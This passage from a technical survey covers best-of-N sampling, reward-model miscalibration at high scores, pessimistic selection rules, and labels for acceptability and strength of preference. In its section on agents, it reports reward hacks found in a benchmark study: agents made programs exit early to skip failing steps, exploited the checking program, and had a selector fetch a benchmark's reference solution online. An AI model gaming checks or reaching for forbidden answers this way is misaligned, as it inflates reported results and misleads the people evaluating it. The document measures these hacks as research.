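Let $u$ be a response's quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at that quantile. Tail calibration means $Q$ is still rising as $u$ approaches 1.

Suppose one of the N draws has quantile $u$. It wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N draws could be the winner, and the quantiles of random responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the winner's quantile has density $N u^{N-1}$. The expected true quality of the returned response is therefore

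$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Gui and colleagues take this framework from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The framework uses only the scores' quantiles, so rescaling the scores makes best-of-N neither better nor worse.

Suppose $Q$ rises in a straight line from 0.3 for the lowest-scoring responses to 0.8 at the 99th percentile, then drops to 0.2 for the top 1 percent. The highest-scoring of $N$ responses comes from that top 1 percent with probability $1 - 0.99^N$.

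| N | Selections from the top 1 percent | Expected quality | Expected quality if the line continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Best-of-64 does worse than a single random draw. But the defect lowers the average quality of a random response by only 0.006, so it would barely show up in a benchmark that averages over all responses.

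### What one more response adds

An extra response changes the outcome only if it outscores the best one so far. The best of the first N lies below quantile $u$ and the new response lies above it with probability $u^N(1-u)$. When that happens, the outcome gains or loses whatever change in $Q$ occurs at $u$. Adding this up over all quantiles gives

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the value of the tenth response depends mostly on the slope of $Q$ near the 90th percentile, and the value of the hundredth on the slope near the 99th. In the example, the ninth response gains 0.0056 from the rising part of $Q$ and loses 0.0055 to the drop at the 99th percentile. The tenth gains 0.0046 and loses 0.0055, so the best choice is N = 9.

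Gui and colleagues prove that $V(N)$ never changes direction more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ never falls, drawing more responses never lowers $V(N)$. If $Q$ has a single peak, so does $V(N)$, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another response doesn't raise $V(N)$.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that for any bounded true quality the curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This can't hold in general. Suppose the only correct responses are those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of score and those above the 99.9th. Accuracy is then 45 percent at N = 1, 76 percent at N = 4, 10 percent at N = 64 and 63 percent at N = 1,000, so the curve turns at least twice. Gui and colleagues note that averaging over easy and hard prompts can also give $Q$ several turns, even when each prompt's own curve has one peak. Accuracy can therefore rise again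 at larger N after it first falls.

A rise in accuracy as N grows doesn't prove that a larger N is safe either. If a defect affects only the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 responses, it changes accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but at N = 30,000, 95 percent of the selected responses come from that group. No test on a finite pool of responses can rule out a decline at a larger N.

### Three kinds of error

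The highest-scoring responses can be worse than those just below them if their scores are high mostly because of error. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit, a very high score requires either high quality or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the responses are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is correct under three error distributions. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal distribution. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than either.

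| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 53% |

To reach a given score, a wrong response needs one more point of error than a correct one. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the score rises, so a response with a high enough score is almost certainly correct. Best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, in line with the shrinkage formula for normal noise, but the improvement becomes very slow.

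With Laplace errors of scale 1, an error one point larger is $e$ times less likely, however large the error already is. The odds of a correct response are therefore $e$ to 1 at every score of 1 or more. As N increases, best-of-N accuracy rises to 73 percent and stays there.

With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 30 is almost as likely as an error of 29, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality. As N grows, best-of-N selects ever more extreme scores and its accuracy returns to that of a random draw. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy in this example peaks at N = 11. With 1 degree of freedom, the tails are even heavier and accuracy peaks at N = 5. They also prove that even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually determines the outcome, because those errors produce nearly all of the most extreme scores.

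Best-of-N can become less accurate than picking a response at random if the reward model's errors are larger on bad responses. This can happen even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose half the responses are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Two thirds of the responses that score 2 are correct, but only 1.5 percent of those that score 5 are, because 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for correct responses and only two and a half above the mean for wrong ones. As N grows, the highest score tends to rise, so the accuracy of the selected response falls toward zero.

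### Tests on simulated and real responses

Gui and colleagues first simulated 162 combinations of quality distribution, error type and correlation between score and quality, with N up to 512 draws. In the 54 combinations that match the theory's assumptions, true quality never fell as N grew with normal errors, and never clearly fell with Laplace errors. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it fell at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls.

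A more accurate reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the later fall in quality from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. In a separate set of simulations with larger errors on bad responses, quality still fell by 0.6 standard deviations between N = 32 and N = 512, even though the reward model had 83 percent rank accuracy. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but real reward models may not make these kinds of errors.

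In a test on real responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Several reward models scored these answers with and without the question. When the Tulu 3 reward model scored answers with the question, best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 64 and did not fall significantly afterwards. Without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256. The top 1 percent of answers by score were 5 points more accurate than average when the model was given the question, but 3 points less accurate than average when it was not.

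When the reward model scored answers without their questions, a change of format may have caused much of the failure. Each answer stood alone as if the user had written it, which differs from the reward model's normal input. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" and left the answer in its usual place in the conversation. Accuracy then peaked at N = 96, with no significant fall afterward, which suggests that the missing question alone didn't cause the failure. Length doesn't explain it either, since the top answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest. They also contained fewer equations and marked a final answer less often.

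Of the 16 combinations of reward model, task and format in the original experiment, only this one had a statistically supported decline. With a stronger reward model from Skywork, results on the same problems kept improving up to N = 256, even without the question.

The researchers then used public data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which has 32 responses per prompt and labels each one as correct or incorrect. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were more accurate than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems.

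In those six cases, the wrong programs with high scores looked polished. They were longer than other wrong programs and more likely to define the requested function, document it and add an explanation outside the code. They were less likely to contain examples or checks. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six cases. With Eurus-RM-7B, it peaked at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. In three other cases, best-of-N clearly reduced accuracy from N = 2 onwards, with losses of 8 to 17 points by N = 32.

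The failures in code also showed up in ordinary rank accuracy, which was below 50 percent on this task for four of the six reward models. Those four put wrong programs above correct ones more often than not. Across all the data, rank accuracy was almost as good as the quality of the top four responses at predicting where a lower N would help, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.98. Tail calibration is most useful for a reward model that ranks well overall but badly at the top, and this data contains no clear example of one. However, with only 32 responses per prompt, the data couldn't reveal a defect confined to the top 1 percent.

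### Setting a cap on N

To choose a safe N, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each task in half. On the first half, they compare the average accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with that of all 32. If the top four are less accurate, they choose the N between 1 and 32 that gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they leave N at 32. They measure the result on the other half, so that they don't test a cap on the same prompts they used to choose it. Then they swap the halves and repeat the procedure.

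The procedure raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across the 65 combinations, compared with always using N = 32. Almost all of the gain came from the six failures in code, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. Four of those six gains remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The procedure requires responses that have already been marked right or wrong. For MBPP+, using half of the prompts with 32 responses each means marking about 8,000 programs, which automatic tests can do easily. If the prompts asked for advice instead, people would have to judge that many responses themselves.

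A cap also applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. Eurus's top four programs were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did, so a developer who changes the language model has to repeat the audit. The audit also can't support any N larger than the pool, so best-of-256 needs at least 256 marked responses per prompt.

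### Drawing many responses without always taking the top one

Khalaf and colleagues study rules that are less aggressive than taking the highest score. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and returns response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its reward model score. At $\lambda = 0$ each of the N responses is equally likely to be returned, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

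In soft best-of-N, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter again. If the candidates are the four responses from the first example and $\lambda = 1$, it returns D 64 percent of the time with the first reward model and 86 percent with the second, the same rates as PPO's ideal policy at $\beta = 1$. Replacing the scores with quantiles removes this dependence, and Khalaf and colleagues use quantiles in their analysis.

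They also propose best-of-Poisson, which has one setting instead of two. It draws one response plus a random number of extra responses, sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and returns the one with the highest score. With quantile rewards, this comes very close to PPO's ideal policy: for the same average reward, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 nats higher. A developer can therefore closely approximate that ideal policy without training anything, by generating an average of $\mu + 1$ responses per answer.

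Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses with both a reward score and a measure of true quality to find the value of N, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ at which true quality stops rising. Like the audit of the top four, it needs labelled outcomes.

Soft selection has no clear advantage over a cap on the public data. Gui and colleagues tested a version that uses quantiles and picks $\lambda$ on one half of the prompts. On the six failures in code, it gained 9.2 points, the same as the cap. In the worked example, soft selection with quantile scores and unlimited draws reaches an expected quality of at most 0.70, which best-of-9 also achieves. Lowering $\lambda$ makes soft selection return fewer responses from the bad top 1 percent, but also more mediocre ones.

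### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on the reward model's error and on coverage. The error, $\varepsilon$, is the root-mean-square difference between the score and true quality on the reference policy's responses. Coverage, $C$, measures how much the desired policy differs from the reference policy. If the desired policy returns a random response from the best 1 percent of the reference policy's responses, $C$ is 100.

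Every selection rule provably falls short of the desired policy by at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in some cases. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shortfall in true quality is at least 0.125. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can match the best possible guarantee, but only under a strict assumption about coverage, and its quality degrades once N is too large.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making a rare response common much more heavily. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's probability by a factor that is zero below some cutoff score and grows linearly above it. Under a KL penalty, the factor grows exponentially with the score.

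Suppose the reference policy writes a bad response once in 1,000 draws, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above every other response, all of which score the same. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 returns the bad response 96 percent of the time. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63 percent of the time. The ideal policy under the chi-squared penalty, with the same coefficient, returns it about 1 percent of the time.

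Huang and colleagues' algorithm draws N responses and accepts or rejects them at random so that its output approximates the chi-squared policy. More draws bring the output closer to that policy instead of pushing it further into the top of the score range. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of Huang and colleagues' algorithm rose and levelled off.

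This protection depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect best-of-N. As with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the coefficient. The error measure $\varepsilon$ also changes when selection does not. Adding 7 to every score would make $\varepsilon$ very large, but both best-of-N and the chi-squared policy would return the same responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too conservative for this sort of reason.

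In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) decide how cautious to be by estimating how heavy the upper tail of the score distribution is. In their theory, picking the top-scoring response is better when the tail is light, because a very high score then probably marks an excellent response, while more caution is better when the tail is heavy. They use the estimate to set a penalty from the Tsallis family of divergences, which includes KL and chi-squared. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

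The shape of the scores can be measured without labels, but it doesn't show whether the responses at the top are good. A reward model that gives extreme scores mainly to excellent answers could produce the same scores as one that gives them to terrible answers. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap would help from the spread of the top scores, and got an AUC of 0.36, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They used a simpler measure than Hsu and colleagues, and their data didn't allow a direct comparison.

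### Correct and wrong answers compete for the top score

When every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) base their analysis on this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

Going from one response to two helps exactly when a correct response outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Rank accuracy on the problem therefore determines whether the curve initially rises or falls, while the tails of the score distributions determine its behavior at large N. The six failures in code are consistent with the role of rank accuracy, since the two reward models above 50 percent did best at N = 2 and the four below 50 percent did best at N = 1.

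If both groups of scores follow normal distributions, accuracy rises and then falls when correct responses have the higher mean and wrong ones have the larger standard deviation. Let $m$ be the difference between the means and $s$ the difference between the standard deviations. The highest of $n$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate point at which wrong answers catch up:

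$$n^* = e^{m^2/(2s^2)}$$

With means 3 points apart and standard deviations of 1 and 2, $n^*$ is about 90. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5 instead, $n^*$ is about 66 million. A small error in the estimated spread can therefore determine whether sampling stops early or never stops.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics, proof and coding problems with six reward models. In the three combinations of dataset and language model they describe in detail, correct responses always had the higher average score. For five of the six reward models, wrong responses also had the larger spread in all three combinations. On grade-school mathematics, for example, scores from the RAMO reward model had a variance of 1.4 for wrong answers and 0.49 for correct ones. This pattern eventually leads to a decline, yet Gui and colleagues saw almost no declines in mathematics,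 perhaps partly because they stopped at 256 responses per problem and $n^*$ can be far larger.

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. After drawing at least 32 responses to a problem, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. They assume the component with the higher mean contains the correct responses. If the other component has the larger spread and the estimated $n^*$ is no larger than the number of responses so far, they stop and return the best response found.

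The rule reduced the decline on problems where more draws lowered accuracy, but didn't prevent it. In one set of results, accuracy on those problems fell from 19 percent at the smallest budget to 6 percent at the largest without the rule, and to 12 percent with it. The rule also saved 32 percent of the computation at the largest budget. Where accuracy kept rising with N, stopping early didn't improve accuracy.

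Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the two components fails when wrong answers score higher on average. In four of the six coding failures, the reward model usually scored wrong programs above correct ones. The stopping rule would probably have treated the wrong programs as correct in those cases, so a developer without labels can't rely on it to catch the worst reward models.

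### Best-of-N at every step of an agent's work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-N to each action instead of to the finished work. At every turn, one language model proposes N actions, and a second, more capable one picks the action it judges most likely to make progress. The computer runs only that action. The second model compares the candidates directly and returns the number of its choice, so there are no scores to calibrate, but it can still choose wrongly.

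They tested this in November 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks. With Qwen3.6-35B proposing the actions, the pass rate rose from 47.5 percent to 52.8 percent at N = 4 and 55.2 percent at N = 8. With the stronger K2-Horizon, it rose from 73.3 percent to 77.9 percent at N = 4 and 76.7 percent at N = 8. Agents needed 40 to 50 percent fewer turns, but each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total.

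A selector that rewards apparent progress might favour cheating, so Bhandari and colleagues had another language model examine all 2,300 passing attempts. It judged 17 to be hacks. The rate was 0.9 percent without best-of-N and 0.7 percent with it, with nine cases at N = 4 and four at N = 8. Thirteen of the 17 exploited the computer environment or the program that checks the result. In three of these, the agent made a program exit early to skip the step that crashed. The other four fetched an answer from outside. In one of them, the selector itself chose to look online for the benchmark's files, and in later turns to download them and read the reference solution.

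Hacks such as tampering with tests or copying a solution make bad attempts pass, so the recorded pass rate is too high. The decline at large N in the earlier examples is a different problem, in which the selector picks worse responses as it gets more to choose from. Those responses can be honest mistakes, like the polished but wrong Python programs. Examining only the passing attempts can't detect such a decline, because the additional mistakes would be among the failures. The evidence against a decline is the pass rate, which stayed above the baseline at both values of N, and the low number of hacks makes that pass rate more trustworthy.

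A score can also be gamed without lowering quality. Wahi describes a prompt change that copied the vocabulary a language-model judge favoured. This raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23 to 80 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

Using N = 8 is riskier for an agent than for a single answer because the agent selects an action at every turn. If the selector's preferences are unreliable for the top 1 percent of candidate actions, each turn has an 8 percent chance of including such an action. With Kimi-K3 as selector at N = 8, an agent took 34 turns on average, and the chance of at least one such action over that many turns is about 94 percent.

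## Labels for acceptability and for strength of preference

Best-of-N always returns a response, even when all N are bad, and neither capping N nor ranking the responses perfectly prevents this. An ordinary preference label records only that the labeler preferred A to B. It doesn't record whether they thought both were excellent or both were useless, or how strongly they preferred A. Some researchers therefore also collect labels for acceptability, which give the scores a meaningful zero, and labels for strength of preference, which help set the gaps between scores.

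### An option to reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let labelers reject all the responses they are shown. Economists call this choice an outside option, as when a shopper leaves without buying anything.

Some datasets include a label for acceptability. Of the Chatbot Arena votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0 percent were for "both are bad". In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues let annotators choose "Neither response is valid", but excluded those labels from training. Their best reward model scored the responses in RewardBench from −33.5 to 2.7, but its training did not set zero, or any other score, as the threshold for a good enough response.

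Rho and Lee train on the rejections. Suppose a labeler sees $J$ responses to a prompt. Response $i$ has an average appeal $a_i$, and rejecting everything has an appeal $a_0$, which acts as the standard for that prompt. The standard may be high for a factual question and low for a creative request. The labeler's judgement adds a random error to each appeal, and the labeler picks the option with the highest total, $U_i = a_i + \epsilon_i$. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\epsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. It follows that

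$$P\big(e^{-U_i} > z\big) = \exp\big(-z\,e^{a_i}\big)$$

so $e^{-U_i}$ is distributed like the time until a random alarm rings, with rate $e^{a_i}$. The option with the highest $U_i$ is the alarm that rings first, and the chance of a given alarm ringing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Dividing every rate by $e^{a_0}$ and writing $r_i = a_i - a_0$ gives

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r_j}}$$

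The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{r_i}$, so

$$r_i = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

The score is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejection. When a response is the only option, labelers accept it half the time if its score is 0, so a score of 0 means just acceptable, and 73 percent of the time if its score is 1. When the options are two responses with scores of 1 and −1, labelers choose the first 67 percent of the time and the second 9 percent of the time, and they reject both 24 percent of the time.

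The gap between two scores still gives the log-odds of preferring one response to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But adding a constant to every score for a prompt now changes the predicted rate of rejection, so the labels determine where zero lies. The position of zero doesn't affect which response best-of-N returns or PPO's average update, but it matters when deciding whether to show a response. Zero could also serve as the reference score for the centred log-sigmoid reward, which otherwise needs a separately chosen reference response, though Rho and Lee don't test this.

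The formula assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when the responses are alike. Suppose labelers accept a response half the time, and the developer offers it together with a near-copy. Someone who dislikes one will dislike the other, so labelers should still reject both about 50 percent of the time, but the formula predicts 33 percent if both score 0. A reward model trained on many such pairs would fit the real rejection rate by scoring both responses at −0.69, and so would score a barely acceptable response as unacceptable.

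Rho and Lee acknowledge that related options would need a richer model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of similarity between options by asking language-model judges to choose among three answers. As expected, a near-copy of an answer took votes mainly from that answer, but the shift in log-odds was only 0.10, and it was weaker when they compared choices within a prompt.

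### What can move the zero

If labelers reject most pairs, a developer may want to discard some rejections to balance the dataset. This would make the scores too high. Let $Q$ be the natural share of labels that go to an option, and $H$ its share after rebalancing. The score of response $i$ shifts by

$$\log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}$$

where option 0 is rejection. Suppose labelers reject 60 percent of pairs and choose each of the two positions 20 percent of the time. Rebalancing to one third each adds $\log 3$, or 1.1, to every score. A response that labelers would accept only 25 percent of the time now scores 0. The gaps between responses don't change, so a test of rank accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

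Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing. A developer who knows both sets of shares could use their formula to subtract the shift afterwards, but the natural proportions are still worth keeping because a high rejection rate indicates that the policy rarely writes acceptable responses. The remedy for that is to improve the policy.

The zero point can also become outdated. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in "both are bad" votes. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the website, it attributes the rest of the rise to the judges. If people's standards rise, a reward model trained on last year's rejections will give passing scores to responses that people would now reject.

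### Best of mini-N in-loop

If a reward score of zero separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, a developer can stop sampling once a response is acceptable, or return nothing if no response is. Rho and Lee's procedure divides a budget of N responses into batches.

1. Draw a batch of responses and score them.
2. Compare the highest score so far with a threshold.
3. If it exceeds the threshold, return that response and stop. Otherwise draw another batch.
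4. If the budget runs out, return the best response found or abstain, for example by passing the request to a person.

A threshold of 0 makes the procedure fast, but it becomes less reliable as N grows. If every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable, but the reward model mistakenly scores 1 percent of them above 0, the best of 32 responses scores above 0 about 28 percent of the time. Rho and Lee call it a false acceptance when the winning response scores above 0 but is unacceptable, and they argue that false acceptances become more common with N on prompts where good responses are very rare.

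For uses where reliability matters more than speed, they raise the threshold as the number of draws grows. Let $F$ be the distribution of scores on hard prompts. The threshold $\tau_N$ satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

which keeps the chance of the best of N passing equal to the chance of one response passing at a threshold of 0. In the example, the threshold for 32 draws would lie at about the top 1 in 3,200 scores.

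To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and tested whether fewer than 5 percent of responses were acceptable. At their significance level, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses scores above 0. Responses are judged by the reward model's scores, so if the model often overrates bad responses to a prompt, the procedure won't classify that prompt as hard. The thresholds also limit the risk of passing a bad response only at each check. The risk over the whole run can be higher, because there is a check after every batch.

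### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews from IMDB, using a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. The policy had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier's score, from −1 to 1, as the true quality and counted any score above 0 as acceptable.

With plain best-of-N, false acceptances (bad responses that the reward model scores above 0) rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. Users would not necessarily see twice as many bad reviews, because at N = 1 plain sampling also returns bad responses that score below 0, which don't count as false acceptances. Average true quality rose with N, but a score above 0 became a less reliable sign that the response was acceptable.

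The table compares plain best-of-32 with two versions of the new method, each using up to two batches of 16. Each row covers 2,000 outcomes. "Approved" means the best response scored above the threshold.

| Method | Unacceptable but approved | Acceptable but not approved | Share of approved responses that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-32, threshold 0 | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches, raised thresholds | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |
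| Two batches, threshold 0 | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |

Raising the thresholds cut false acceptances by 70 percent, but the system would have abstained in 884 cases (44 percent), even though it had an acceptable response in 548 of them. The reduction came from the higher thresholds rather than the batches, since batches with a threshold of 0 produced slightly more false acceptances than plain best-of-32. The batches did cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

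Rho and Lee used simulated labelers instead of people. They generated each choice by adding Gumbel noise to the classifier's scores, so the labels followed the assumed formula exactly, which favours the method. Rejection always had an appeal of 0, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward model can learn standards that differ between prompts, which is the main attraction of the outside option. The experiment does show that the training and the thresholds work when the assumptions hold.

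### What ordinary choices reveal about strength

An outside option sets the zero point of the reward scale, but strength of preference concerns the differences between scores. Ordinary choices already contain some information about these differences, which the Bradley–Terry loss fits to how often each response wins. This works only because labelers are inconsistent. If everyone always picked the better response, a tiny improvement and an enormous one would both win every time.

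Most pairs get only one label, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a correct but blunt answer and a vague but polite one, and labelers choose the blunt answer in 73. A network that responds smoothly to these features can't easily fit each label separately, so it lowers its loss most by learning a gap of about 1 between the two answers' scores. *ResponseRank* describes implicit strength this way but notes that the information is weak, because it depends on the network's assumptions and on the data.

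*ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model has learned strength of preference. For random pairs of items, it is the correlation between the size of the true difference in quality and the size of the predicted score gap, ignoring which item is ahead. A value of 0 means that the model has learned nothing about distances. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored well above 0 in simulations where the true differences were known. Doubling every score doesn't change the correlation, so a model can have a perfect distance correlation and poor pairwise calibration.

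Cleaning the data can remove some of the information about strength of preference. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia excluded the 22 percent of pairs on which the annotators' average preference rounded to zero. Training on those pairs would teach a reward model when the gap between two scores should be small.

### Margins in the loss

A more direct approach is to ask labelers how much better the winner is. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), using four ratings from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". It turned each rating into a margin $m$ and trained its helpfulness reward model with the loss

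$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The chosen response now has to lead by $m$ more points to achieve the same loss. Meta tried a small set of margins, from 0 to 1, and a large set, from 0 to 3. Average accuracy rose from 62.5 percent without margins to 63.0 with the small set and 62.9 with the large one. The large margins raised accuracy most on clearly different pairs but slightly reduced it on the most similar ones. They also pushed the scores toward two extremes. PPO can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards, so *Llama 2* recommends work on calibration.

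Adding a margin to the loss can make a reward model overstate how much labelers agree. Suppose 73 percent of labelers prefer A to B, the rest prefer B, and all of them call their choice significantly better. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when A scores 1 point higher than B, which correctly predicts that 73 percent prefer A. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.65, which predicts 84 percent. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at a gap of 3.54, which predicts 97 percent.

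Later results gave developers little reason to keep the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped it because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia compared three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, and a margin loss and the ordinary loss both reached 91.5 percent accuracy on RewardBench. Lambert writes that most projects discard ratings of strength and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

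Other uses of the same ratings look more promising. The third Nvidia loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the rating, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and the model trained with it reached 92.7 percent. This works like repeating the strong preferences in the dataset. In the example where 73 percent prefer A and everyone feels equally strongly, the score gap that minimizes the loss is still 1. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) convert differences in quality into target probabilities. A modest difference might become a target of 73 percent, so training widens a score gap that is too narrow and narrows one that is too wide. They report better-calibrated models.

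Developers can also obtain margins without human ratings. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 supply the margins and raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 60.8 to 61.7 percent. They also propose using the reward model's average score gap as the margin for every pair whose gap is below average. This second method uses no human evidence of how strong each preference is, so it can widen the gap between two responses that are about equally good.

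### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* uses strength labels to sort comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to produce score gaps in the same order. It does not convert the labels into numerical margins.

Strength of preference can be inferred from a labeler's stated rating, agreement among several labelers, or response time, since people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. None of these signals is comparable across all labelers and comparisons. For example, five seconds may be quick for one labeler and slow for another, and long responses take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same labeler. It uses only the order of the times, so one unusually long time, such as when a labeler takes a break, doesn't distort the result.

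Suppose a group has two comparisons. The winner leads by a gap $g_1$ in the stronger one and $g_2$ in the weaker one. The method adds an anchor with a fixed value of 0, representing no preference, and places it last. The probability of the full ranking is

$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}$$

This applies the formula for choosing among options with an outside option twice, first to pick the strongest comparison and then to pick again from the rest. The anchor trains the model to give both winners a positive lead. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.72 for gaps of 2 and 1, and 1.53 for gaps of 1 and 2. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which preference was labeled stronger. If a group contains only one comparison, the new loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can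 mix pairs that have strength labels with pairs that don't.

In simulations with artificial response times, the new method matched the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data and achieved higher distance correlations. Shuffling the response times made the results much worse, which confirms that the times were informative. However, the simulations were designed with a link between response time and strength of preference.

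The test on real data used MultiPref, which has four annotations for each comparison. Ranking comparisons by how much annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over a Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final result with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking by the preference strength that annotators stated raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time performed poorly, possibly because annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, which obscured how long they took to choose.

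The evidence is strongest for annotator agreement, which is also the most expensive signal because each pair needs several labels. Using 30 percent fewer pairs therefore saves labels only if the developer would have collected several per pair anyway. The experiment also doesn't show whether training directly on the share of annotators who chose each response would work as well as ranking, because the Bradley–Terry baseline used no information about strength of preference.

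Better gaps on the simulated data don't guarantee calibrated probabilities. The ranking loss widens the difference between two gaps to get their order right, even if the real difference in strength is small. *ResponseRank* says that its scores generally differ from the scores that pairwise choices alone would produce, so a developer who needs pairwise calibration would need to test it after training. The study also didn't train a language model with the new reward models. Its reinforcement learning experiments covered simulated robots and driving, where policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

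### Agreement and importance

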